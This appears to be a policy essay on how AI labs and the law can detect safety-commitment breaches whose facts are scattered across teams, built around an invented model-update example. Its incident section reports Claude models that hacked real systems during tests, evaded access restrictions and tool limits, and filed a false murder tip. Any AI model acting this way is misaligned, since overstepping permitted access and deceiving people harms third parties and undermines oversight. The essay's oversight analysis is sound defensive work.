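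The evidence is limited to Claude models, and a Claude model also did the labelling. Testing, discovery and fixing consistently explained part of the gap on the news task for only one of the five models. The researchers also tested consulting proposals and found a clear gap for an older model but smaller gaps for most of the others. On that task, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command did better than an agent working alone.

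A lab could still borrow the main idea with little effort by naming one person who must check each safety commitment as a whole and can stop a launch. OpenAI's new security alerts give several teams the facts at once, but it also matters which team has to act first.

### When staff talk to each other

Unlike the coders in this experiment, people at a lab spend time with each other. They eat together, change teams and complain. One OpenAI director learned of Microsoft's test in India from an employee's remark after a board meeting.

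Acquaintance seems to help people piece together scattered information, as they must to detect a split breach. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave small groups the clues to a crime. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When single members held critical clues, groups in which at least two people already knew each other were most likely to identify the culprit. These groups pooled their information, while strangers tended only to add up their opinions. A friend on the evaluation team may therefore help a worried engineer more than another meeting with colleagues who have read the same documents. Tenting, as OpenAI reportedly practised it, cuts off such conversations.

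Mills's article for Axios is good evidence that concern spreads widely. More than two dozen sources described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to deploy future models only internally, and even whether to train new ones. Employees at several labs told her that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. But the article doesn't identify a safety commitment that either company broke, or a date when it might have broken one.

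The hidden-profile experiments suggest one reason. Hundreds of employees can see that a new model is powerful and hard to control, so they talk about that with each other and with reporters, while perhaps three know when a particular test ended. Mills may also have left out details to protect her sources, or there may have been no breach to describe. The article therefore provides little evidence either way about hidden breaches, but a verifier could reasonably treat widespread unease about internal models as a reason to ask for the records of their use.

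Specific talk can fail too. Sprague had the right theory about the ignition switch but made no progress with it while DeGiorgio denied the change. Hilton recalls that people at OpenAI who knew about the India test ignored it. Talk seems to help most when it includes a checkable detail and someone present knows what the company promised and is willing to look up the rest.

Suppose an evaluator testing the new model has lunch with an engineer from the tools team on the 20th. If they only agree that management is in too much of a hurry, they leave more worried but without any new facts. But the evaluator might mention that the tests will run until the 28th, and the engineer might reply that the coding assistant has been far better since it switched to something called Heron on the 14th. They would then have two of the three facts and a good guess at the third, which the registry team could confirm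 if either of them has permission to ask.

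## Which combined records would show the breach, and who can see them

The evaluator and the engineer at lunch found two of the three facts about Heron by luck. A lab's records usually contain all three, and someone with access to the right systems could compare them in a few minutes without knowing anyone on another team.

### Five records and four checks

To check a commitment about training, testing or use, an investigator mostly needs five records:

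- Computing jobs and budgets, showing what ran, on how many chips, for how long, and which team paid.
- A register of models, listing each model's names, file hashes and ancestry (the earlier models its developers built it from).
- Evaluation results, showing which file the evaluators tested, how, and when they finished.
- Approvals and exceptions, with their dates, conditions and the people who granted them.
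- Access logs, showing who used which model file, and when.

Different teams usually keep these records, for reasons that have little to do with safety commitments. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests a similar list for an international halt to some AI research. Governments would require AI developers to keep auditable records of meetings, code changes and computing workloads, and inspectors could compare these with what they can see themselves, such as product releases. A lab could use the same records to check itself.

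An investigator can then join the records, which means matching entries that concern the same model. The joined records can answer four questions.

To check whether every large computing job belongs to a declared model, the investigator goes through the job log and looks up each job's output in the register. Unlike compute accounting, which compares totals, this check can show which job is unexplained. It needs a cut-off because a lab runs a great many small jobs, but a lot of work can fall below any cut-off. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The check therefore suits a limit on training compute much better than a promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait, which restricts research.

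To check whether every model in use traces to a tested version, the investigator reads the access logs for the hash of each file that staff used, then looks for an evaluation of that file. If there isn't one, the investigator traces the file's ancestry in the register to the nearest tested version and checks the job log for how much training came in between.

Checking whether every approval came before the first access mostly means comparing dates, but the approval also has to cover the same file and the same kind of use. Helen Toner did a small version of this check when she asked for the documents behind Altman's claim that three features had been approved.

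An investigator can check whether exceptions pile up on one model by sorting the requests by model. Most approval systems presumably sort them by the manager who made them. Sorting by model puts the testers approved by the four managers, six each, into one group of 24, which is over the limit of 20. Sorting by model ancestry also helps, since a new version of the same model may start a new count.

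### Six entries about one model

In this invented example, a lab has promised to evaluate every model before staff use it, and again if further training increases its training compute by more than 10 percent. An investigator collects six entries about a model called Kestrel.

| Row | Record | Date and time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computing jobs | 20 March to 18 April | 20,000 chips run for 30 days and produce file a91 |
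| 2 | Evaluations | 30 April | Evaluators finish all required tests on a91 |
| 3 | Approvals | 2 May, 01:10 | Safety officer approves Kestrel (a91) for staff use |
| 4 | Access log | 1 May, 18:30 | Coding assistant starts using Kestrel (a91) |
| 5 | Computing jobs | 3 to 11 May | 8,000 chips train a91 for nine more days and produce file c37 |
| 6 | Access log | 14 May, 09:00 | Coding assistant loads an update to Kestrel (c37) |

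Each row looks normal on its own. Labs often train a model further after testing it, so row 5 would not seem unusual to the infrastructure team. The tools team routinely installs updates like the one in row 6.

Staff have been using the file c37 since 14 May, but the evaluators tested only a91. That could still be allowed, because the promise permits small updates without a new test. But the first training job took 600,000 chip-days and the second took 72,000. If the chips were equally busy in both, the second job added 12 percent more training, which is too much to count as a small update, and the lab should have run the tests again.

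The investigator should check how busy the chips were before accusing anyone. If utilisation was 40 percent in the first job and 30 percent in the second, the extra training added only 9 percent and the lab kept its promise. To establish the breach, the investigator therefore needs rows 1, 2, 5 and 6, the two utilisation figures, and some assurance that nobody, including contractors, tested c37 and filed the results elsewhere.

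An executive who asked only whether the lab had tested and approved Kestrel would hear "yes" to both questions. The lab kept the name when it changed the file, much as General Motors kept its part number.

Rows 3 and 4 produce a false alarm. Staff seem to have started using Kestrel on 1 May, the day before the approval, and a program that compares dates would flag this. But the approval system records times in UTC (the international standard), while the access log uses California time, which is seven hours behind UTC in May. The first use was therefore at 01:30 UTC on 2 May, 20 minutes after the approval. To clear the alarm, the investigator converts the times, then confirms the offset with an event that both systems recorded.

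### What defeats the checks

The simplest obstacle is a missing identifier. If the access log contained only the name Kestrel, rows 4 and 6 would appear to refer to the same model, and nobody could match the model in row 6 to the training job that produced it. Labs can avoid this by having servers automatically record a file's hash whenever they load it.

Readers of a lab's published reports face a similar problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and a model labelled "Model 2". An employee who wanted to compare the report with what they had seen at work would first have to find out which model "Model 2" was.

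Someone can also alter a record later. Scher mentions one defence, a cryptographically signed ledger of a developer's code that auditors can examine afterwards. If each entry in a ledger includes a hash of the one before it, nobody can change an old entry without making every later hash differ from those in a copy held outside the team. A ledger doesn't help if an entry was false from the start.

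Perhaps more often, the record no longer exists. If a lab deletes its access logs after 30 days, an investigator who arrives in July can't learn which file staff used on 14 May. In spring 2026, Anthropic finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. In May it decided not to set a new public goal for retention, explaining that it had already begun a major project to improve retention for certain future models and that a separate deadline wouldn't help.

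Work can also happen where the lab's own systems don't record it properly, such as in a partner's test environment. This happened in the tests in which Claude models hacked three companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access.

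Anthropic then had trouble finding all the cases in its own files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. To save time, it had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August only because they were gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months.

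Even a lab that wants full log coverage may not have it yet. When OpenAI described its new security measures in August 2026, it was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs.

### Who could run the checks

A person with permission to open all five records knows nothing about Kestrel's update until they open them and compare the entries. Many people may have had permission without any of them looking, so an investigator should ask for the list of people who could have looked and, separately, for evidence of who did, such as a search log or a report somebody received.

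The chief executive probably has permission to see more of the company's records than anyone else, but has the least time to read them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly approve each risk report. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They receive the report along with colleagues' criticisms of it. People in these two roles at the constructed lab would know that it had approved Kestrel, but they might never hear about a routine update 12 days later.

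The Responsible Scaling Officer's job comes closest to requiring a combined view. The officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, receives reports of possible violations, and decides how to interpret the policy in doubtful cases. But an officer who relies on approvals sees only what people submit. Nobody submitted c37 in the Kestrel case, so the officer would have to search the access logs to find it.

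OpenAI's safety advisory group has a similar blind spot. It reviews test results before deployment, so it would have seen the evaluation of a91. Its members may each know a good deal about their own departments, but the group considers only the cases brought to it.

Computing and finance planners would see rows 1 and 5, with the budget codes attached, and they can often see across the whole company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power and how well it oversees its AI agents, so somebody there can already gather such data from many teams. Planners are the most likely to notice an unexplained job, but they have little reason to know when an evaluation ended or that 10 percent more training requires another one.

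Security staff, by contrast, have good access logs but little sense of what each model is for. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to store its main security logs in one place and to grant access to model files only temporarily, and only with a written justification and a colleague's approval. With a system like that, the security team at the constructed lab could see who loaded c37 and why. But security teams mostly look for theft, and there is no sign of theft when an authorised engineer loads an authorised file.

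Security staff can also explain anomalies that would confuse everyone else. For example, Anthropic's plans included fake model files as bait for intruders. In the joined records, a decoy would look like a model with no training job and no evaluation, and only the security team could confirm that it was a decoy.

Internal auditors can usually request any team's records, but they tend to check samples. Suppose a lab makes 600 model updates in a year and one breaks a commitment. An auditor who examines 30 at random has a 5 percent chance of picking that one. A program that matches all 600 update records to the evaluation records would find it, provided both sets use the same identifiers.

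Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, and an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The outside review doesn't judge whether the results were good, but it can still establish whether a test came before a launch, because that is a question of procedure and doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. Procedural commitments also last longer than some others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the duty to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer goes back to the policy's first version. The main drawback is delay, since an annual review might reach the Kestrel update 11 months after it happened.

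Directors see even less of the raw records. The labs' board safety committees mostly work from reports that managers prepare. Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on reports of possible violations, whether or not the company found them justified, and prompt notice of any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. These notices only help if someone inside the company suspected a violation. To find the Kestrel breach, a board would have to ask for the combined records.

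Ordinary employees may be able to see more than their job titles suggest. Anthropic shares the full text of each risk report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with everyone who has regular clearance. Each report must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report, as well as decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports. Many employees can therefore compare a specific declaration with what they know from their own work. An engineer who knew that a safeguard had been off for a week in June could check whether the next report disclosed it.

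### Independence from whoever gives the orders

If the chief executive ordered the Kestrel update, most of the people who could discover it would work for the person responsible. The planners, the security team and the safety officer all report to the chief executive, directly or indirectly. The safety officer and the chief executive also share the power to approve models, so a complaint about a bad approval may concern both.

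Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by letting staff report possible violations anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient will be a board member. The policy has no similar provision for complaints about the chief executive, to whom the other executive presumably reports.

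Anthropic says it updated a separate policy on reporting violations in February 2026, adding more channels and a way for staff to inquire informally about potential violations. The informal inquiries may be the more useful change for a split breach, because an engineer who knows only that c37 went live on 14 May could reasonably ask about it without having a violation to report.

The board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the best claim to independence, since they don't work for the chief executive. They usually hear about a risk report after the two executives have approved it. But both bodies must also approve the report if the company justifies its decision largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk rivals already create. The trust must also approve any outside organisation chosen to review a risk report.

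So the most independent people generally have the least information. A lab could address this by giving a board committee its own analyst with direct access to the five records, or by giving outside assessors the same access as employees. The analyst or assessors would need to be able to search without first asking the executive whose decision they were checking.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers will probably need controls that stop even a chief executive or the most privileged engineers from getting around internal rules on using models. Anthropic hasn't promised to meet that standard if other developers don't.

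Signatures from several departments are a safeguard that is easier to set up. Scher suggests that a developer might periodically submit statements from perhaps five or more employees in different divisions, each asserting that no prohibited research is under way, though a highly competent adversary could defeat this. A split breach could go undetected even without an adversary, since five honest employees who each see one fragment could all sign. The safeguard would work better if each person signed for the facts they know. The evaluators would sign for the file they tested and the date they finished, the tools team would sign for the file it loaded, and someone else would compare the two statements.

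### Anthropic's accounts of its own lapses

Anthropic has published two accounts of its own shortcomings that give some idea of how such checks work in practice, though neither describes a breach that somebody deliberately split across teams.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its first safety policy, adopted a year earlier, and found four shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some placeholder tasks in its test of models' autonomy without updating the policy, though the policy's wording may have required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area, the tests weren't designed to show that a model was still a safe distance from the next threshold.

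Joining dates and files would have caught only the late evaluations. To find the missing techniques, someone had to know how evaluators should test a model and then read how they had done it. The other two required a close reading of the policy. The four checks are therefore good at finding events in the wrong order and untested models, but poor at finding badly done tests.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking compliance. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying the extra days had produced better evaluations. This is reasonable, but the company found its own lapses, decided how serious they were, and relaxed one of the rules it had broken. Still, few companies disclose missing a deadline by three days, and without Anthropic's account outsiders would probably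 never have known.

Anthropic published the second account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026. It describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic told each agency, briefed the White House, and described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal.

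Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through an online form for unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It was working on a test that had it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logins, purchases and anything destructive, among other things, but did not forbid submitting forms.

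The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the company's two-month delay in reporting it unacceptable. That would mean Anthropic told them around mid-September, about three weeks before it told the public.

The information was split between two organisations for those two months. The police had a strange message but no reason to connect it with an AI company. Anthropic had a transcript of the test, which presumably recorded what the model had typed and where. Whoever wrote the test's instructions knew what the model was prohibited from doing, but may never have read the transcript. Anyone at Anthropic who listed the forms its models had submitted and compared them with what the test was supposed to involve would have found the tip in July.

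Anthropic was searching its records for a different problem during this period. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes automated monitors that checked transcripts of recent internal evaluations for models that had escaped their test environments, or environments that staff had set up wrongly. The monitors found several faulty set-ups. The Philadelphia test sent a model to real websites on purpose, so a search for unauthorised internet access could easily have missed it.

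According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic responded to the October findings by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That was a strict response to a piece of spam, but Anthropic had taken two months to notice what the model did on a public website. It might take just as long to notice that staff had used a model too early, and a breach of the 14-day wait would be long over by then.

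### AI tools that search the whole company

Labs now produce far more records than people can read. After Anthropic found the fourth break-in, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 working years to review that many. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious.

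At least one lab reportedly has a tool that reads across its staff's communications. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security team uses a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. When a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the team gives the text to the tool, which looks for files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone this way.

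A tool like this could check safety commitments with few changes. The security team could give it the text of a promise instead of a news article. They could then ask for every message or file that mentions when Kestrel's tests ended, which version staff were using, or how long the extra training ran. Messages would help where the formal records lack identifiers, because an engineer may well have written "c37 is live" to a colleague even if the access log recorded only the name.

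If an investigator already knows the facts that make up a breach, the tool's list of who had access to what would also show who could have seen all of them. Suppose 40 people could see Kestrel's evaluation report, 60 could see the job log, and 90 could see the access log, but only three people could see all three. The investigator can then ask whether any of those three people looked at all the records.

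The same search could identify a whistleblower. An engineer who told a regulator about the dates would be on a short list of people who had seen both, and a tool built to trace leaks would produce that list in minutes. Staff who know this may decide not to ask questions. The tool could therefore make a breach easier to find in the records but make staff less willing to mention one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a broader goal, an "eyes on everything" state in which the company would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI analyse them. The AI would look for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the published document describing how Claude should behave. The policy doesn't include broken safety commitments among its examples, but the logs would presumably contain most of what the four checks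 need. Anthropic will grade itself on this public goal but doesn't treat such goals as hard commitments.

Who controls such a tool matters at least as much as what it can read. If the security team runs it for the chief executive, it will probably search for what worries the chief executive. A board committee with the right to run its own searches could instead check whether the company is keeping its promises. To limit the intrusion when AI reviews a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, Scher proposes that the tool report only findings that bear on compliance and keep everything else from the human inspectors. A committee could apply the same rule to staff messages, so that it learns about c37 without reading employees' complaints about their managers.

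Scher also points out that outsiders would struggle to confirm that the right review happens every time, and that the reviewing AI might do the job badly, be open to manipulation, or even work against the review. Warnings about surveillance overreach apply too. When Claude reviews transcripts of Claude's own behaviour, as it did in Anthropic's search, the reviewer and the model under review may share some blind spots. A lab can test for this by planting a few invented breaches like the Kestrel update among its records, without telling the people who run the tool, and counting how many the tool finds.

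The tool should also log its own searches, and the people who use it shouldn't be able to edit that log. If someone ran the Kestrel search on 20 May and got rows 1, 2, 5 and 6, the log would show that at least one person had the combined view six days after the update, even if everyone at the company later remembered it differently.

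## What the law makes of knowledge scattered among employees

Suppose nobody runs that search. All the entries about Kestrel are in the lab's systems, but no employee realises that staff are using a model the lab should have tested again. If a law punishes only companies that *knowingly* break a rule, a court has to decide whether this lab knew.

American courts usually apply the doctrine of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), which makes a company responsible for what any one employee does and knows on the job, as long as the employee means at least partly to benefit the company. Prosecutors who rely on it have to find one person with all the guilty knowledge, and after an accidental breach there may be no such person.

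### The customer with several cheques

The best-known attempt to fill this gap is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Banks had to file a report within 15 days whenever a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough visited one branch of the bank and handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000. The cheques always totalled more than $10,000, and the teller gave him the cash in one bundle. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, after it had received a grand jury subpoena.

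The bank argued that several small cheques didn't amount to one large withdrawal. The court disagreed, because the regulations defined a transaction by the cash that changed hands. But failing to report was a crime only if it was wilful, so the prosecution also had to prove what the bank knew and intended.

The trial judge told the jury that it could find that the bank knew about its duty if any one employee had learned of it on the job. It could also find knowledge if several employees each knew part of the requirement and the parts added up to the whole, because the bank's knowledge was "the totality of what all of the employees know". The jury could find wilfulness if one employee had deliberately failed to file, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, but McDonough and two former head tellers were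 not convicted.

On appeal, the bank complained that the instruction let a jury convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". The First Circuit upheld the instruction, reasoning that corporations "compartmentalize knowledge" by dividing duties into smaller components, and that those components together make up what the company knows about an operation. The court considered it irrelevant whether the staff who handle one component know what the others are doing.

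That reasoning would suit a split breach well, but knowledge at the bank was less divided than it implies. Both head tellers knew about McDonough's withdrawals and about the reporting rules. A former teller testified that one of them, Patricia Murphy, had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees guessed that he was a bookmaker. So the prosecution had evidence that at least one person knew about both the withdrawals and the rules, and the conviction may not have depended on combining employees' knowledge. Later accounts have made that knowledge look more scattered than it was. Diamantis describes several tellers who separately cashed small cheques, as does Elliott in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, but in the opinion McDonough dealt with a single teller on each visit.

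### Carelessness and fraud

The main objection to the collective knowledge doctrine is that it punishes negligence as if it were intent. In Elliott's example, an employee of a tax preparer files a return without realising that it contains false information, while a colleague who knows the information is false is out sick. If the law adds their knowledge together, the firm knowingly filed a false return, although neither employee did anything dishonest. The staff in the Kestrel case are in much the same position.

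Combining employees' states of mind is even harder to justify in fraud cases, because the law requires scienter (an intent to deceive, or at least recklessness) and several employees' innocent intentions don't add up to a guilty one.

In the leading example, Dynex Capital and its subsidiary Merit issued bonds backed by loans for manufactured homes. The share of borrowers behind on their payments rose from 1.35 percent in August 1999 to 5.01 percent in November 2001. A pension fund that had bought about $450,000 of the bonds sued, alleging that the companies had concealed reckless lending. The trial judge found that the fund hadn't adequately alleged scienter against either of the executives it named, but let the claim against the companies continue.

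In *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc* (2008), the Second Circuit reversed this ruling but let the fund rewrite its complaint. To win, investors must prove that some agent of the company did wrong with a guilty state of mind, but they don't always have to name that person in their complaint. The court borrowed an example in which General Motors announces that it sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none. Somebody senior enough to know the claim was false must have approved the announcement, even if outsiders can't tell who.

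Lawyers have emphasised different halves of this ruling. Haas, writing for the firm that represented Dynex, read it as a rejection of collective scienter in *Second Circuit Rejects Collective Scienter Theory*. When the case returned to the trial court, the Southern District of New York noted that a claim against a company can survive without one against a named officer, but that this fund had failed to make such a claim.

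The court's treatment of raw data matters most for a lab. The fund argued that Dynex's executives had access to collection data that would have revealed the bad lending. The Second Circuit found this insufficient because the fund didn't allege that anyone had compiled the data into reports that showed the problem. By that standard, the fact that a lab's chief executive could open all five of its records would be poor evidence that they knew about Kestrel. A search result in their inbox would be much better evidence. But Congress set unusually strict rules for starting a securities fraud case, so a court might accept less in another kind of lawsuit.

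### Having the facts and drawing the conclusion

Diamantis thinks the law is wrong to ignore the difference between information and knowledge. Having information without knowledge is like holding three small sums of money without knowing their total.

Diamantis, in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, applies the collective knowledge doctrine to a bank. Two tellers at different branches each pay $5,500 to the same customer. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. Pooling gives the bank these three facts, but not the conclusion that one customer withdrew $11,000 and the bank must file a report. Somebody still has to match the customer and add the amounts. According to Diamantis, courts describe the doctrine as mere pooling, then attribute the conclusion to the company without saying so. Taken to its limit, this would mean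 that a company knows everything that follows from its employees' combined knowledge, including conclusions that nobody could be expected to reach.

Diamantis instead proposes treating a company as knowing a conclusion only if it lies close enough to what employees already know. He measures this closeness by effort and obviousness. Effort is what it would cost the company to build and run a system that gathers the facts and puts some employee in a position to draw the conclusion. Obviousness depends on how many similar companies have such systems. He wants a large majority, because falling short of what most companies do might show only that a company was careless.

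In the Kestrel case, the effort would be small, because a program could match the lab's records automatically. Showing that the conclusion was obvious would be harder, because there are only a few frontier labs to compare and outsiders know little about their internal systems. If none of the labs ran such a program, the conclusion wouldn't count as obvious, so the industry's neglect would help protect each lab. A court could reduce this problem by comparing labs with banks or drug companies, but it would have to explain why those are similar enough.

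Diamantis also shows why the reason for a split should matter. In his example, a gas pipeline explodes because its operators didn't follow safety standards that only the back office knew about. Perhaps a technical fault had cut the two groups off, or executives thought a better link too expensive, or an executive closed the link to limit the company's liability. Respondeat superior gives the same result each time, since no single employee knew that the company was breaking the rules.

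Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, the law treats someone as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and take deliberate steps not to confirm it. The doctrine may apply to an executive who suspects that staff are using an untested model and tells everyone not to bring them bad news about dates. But Diamantis points out that it fits poorly when an executive keeps other people ignorant, for example by stopping two teams from sharing information.

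Elliott suggests looking at a company's control systems instead of its mind. A thermostat needs to register only "too hot" and "too cold" to do its job, but a bank that checks only for single transactions above $10,000 can't detect a customer who splits a withdrawal into smaller ones, although the law requires it to. Elliott would allow a jury to add up employees' knowledge to show that the bank had the information and lacked an adequate system for using it. The same argument would be an obvious one to make against a company whose tool checks a manager's authority to grant access but not whether the model has passed its tests.

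### Where federal prosecutors stand

Elliott writes that most federal appeals courts have adopted the collective knowledge doctrine but rarely apply it, while Diamantis says that most are unfriendly to it. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) says that courts have sometimes combined employees' knowledge to decide which facts a company knew, but have generally refused to find criminal intent by combining innocent pieces of knowledge. This distinction may explain some of the disagreement.

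A case against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric came close to doing so. Prosecutors told a grand jury that it could charge the company with wilful violations based on the actions of all its employees, and in 2015 the judge let the indictment stand. But the judge later told the trial jury that it could find the company had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. In a 2010 civil case about false claims for government money, another appeals court rejected the use of collective knowledge to prove a company's state of mind.

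The Justice Department has also moved away from the doctrine. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, who was running its Criminal Division, said enforcement of the foreign bribery law should focus on individuals' misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". That December, Galeotti and Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge a person. Galeotti acknowledged there may be exceptions.

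Nyquist and her colleagues, who work for the law firm Covington & Burling, say that companies facing prosecution would welcome such a change. But they advise companies to avoid any appearance of taking advantage of silos, because the department may regard that as intentional. Courts have also recognised that a company might be deliberately indifferent to the truth if its structure kept it from learning the relevant facts. As of March 2026, then, a lab whose staff had accidentally scattered the facts about Kestrel would have had little to fear from federal prosecutors, but an email explaining why two teams mustn't talk could have put it at greater risk of prosecution.

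### California's penalties

A lab can break its published framework under SB 53 without knowing it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million that breaks its framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

This provision doesn't mention knowledge or intent. To win a case about Kestrel, the attorney general would presumably need to prove only that the framework required another test and that the lab didn't run it. The records could show both even if every employee had acted in good faith.

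The maximum penalty of one million dollars is small for companies of this size, only 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the rule starts to apply. The act also doesn't specify whether two weeks of using an untested model is one violation or many, which could matter more than the maximum.

Knowledge becomes relevant again when the company makes statements about its compliance. The act prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a spokesperson announces on 20 May that the lab has tested every model its staff use. The spokesperson had asked the evaluators whether Kestrel passed, and the evaluators had truthfully said yes. The spokesperson believed the announcement, so a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable not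 to ask which file staff were using. It might well consider how easily the lab could have found out, as Diamantis proposes for deciding what a company knows.

### Whom the whistleblower rules cover

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include deaths caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The rules very likely cover an evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities, but probably not an engineer who maintains the staff's coding assistant or a planner who schedules chips. They may also exclude an outside contractor who runs safety tests, because the definition refers to employees.

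A developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Since the act requires large developers to follow their frameworks, an employee can report a breach of a framework as a violation of the act.

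An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to what the company did to them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

Large developers must also provide a way for covered employees to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. A complaint about a chief executive can therefore reach the board without going through them.

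This internal channel has a lower standard: employees can use it if they believe in good faith that their information "indicates" a violation or a danger, even if they know only some of the facts. But the ban on retaliation still applies only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who reports a hunch in good faith may have no protection except anonymity, which is weak when five people knew the fact in the report.

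Other staff depend on California Labor Code section 1102.5, which, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, protects California workers from retaliation for reporting a violation of any law or regulation to the government or within their company. It doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law. Until SB 53, it therefore didn't cover most reports of broken safety commitments, because a lab could legally abandon a voluntary framework. In SB 53, the California Legislature made compliance with a published framework a legal duty and expressly preserved other employees' rights to report violations under section 1102.5.

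A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more kinds of report. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that it would cover a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also cover security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model, and no contract could waive its protections. Employees would have to report internally or to government officials, so talking to a journalist wouldn't be protected. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with a group of three Republican and three Democratic senators. It was still before Congress in June 2025, when Bullock and Arnold considered it as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. An employee should check whether it has become law before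 relying on it.

Even a protected employee may worry about revealing trade secrets, since test dates and details of training runs can be commercially sensitive. LawAI notes that since 2016, federal law has offered immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This helps someone who has good reason to suspect a breach but can't yet prove it.

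### An evaluator, an engineer and a planner

Suppose the lab in the Kestrel case is a large developer in California, its model is big enough for SB 53 to apply, and its published framework contains its promise about retesting. Three employees each know one fact from their own work.

| Employee | Fact | Main protection | If they report only this fact | If they know all three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
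| Evaluator | The evaluators tested a91 and never tested c37 | SB 53 | doubtful | very probably protected |
| Engineer | Staff have used c37 since 14 May | Section 1102.5 | doubtful | very probably protected |
| Planner | c37 had 12 percent more training than a91 | Section 1102.5 | doubtful | very probably protected |

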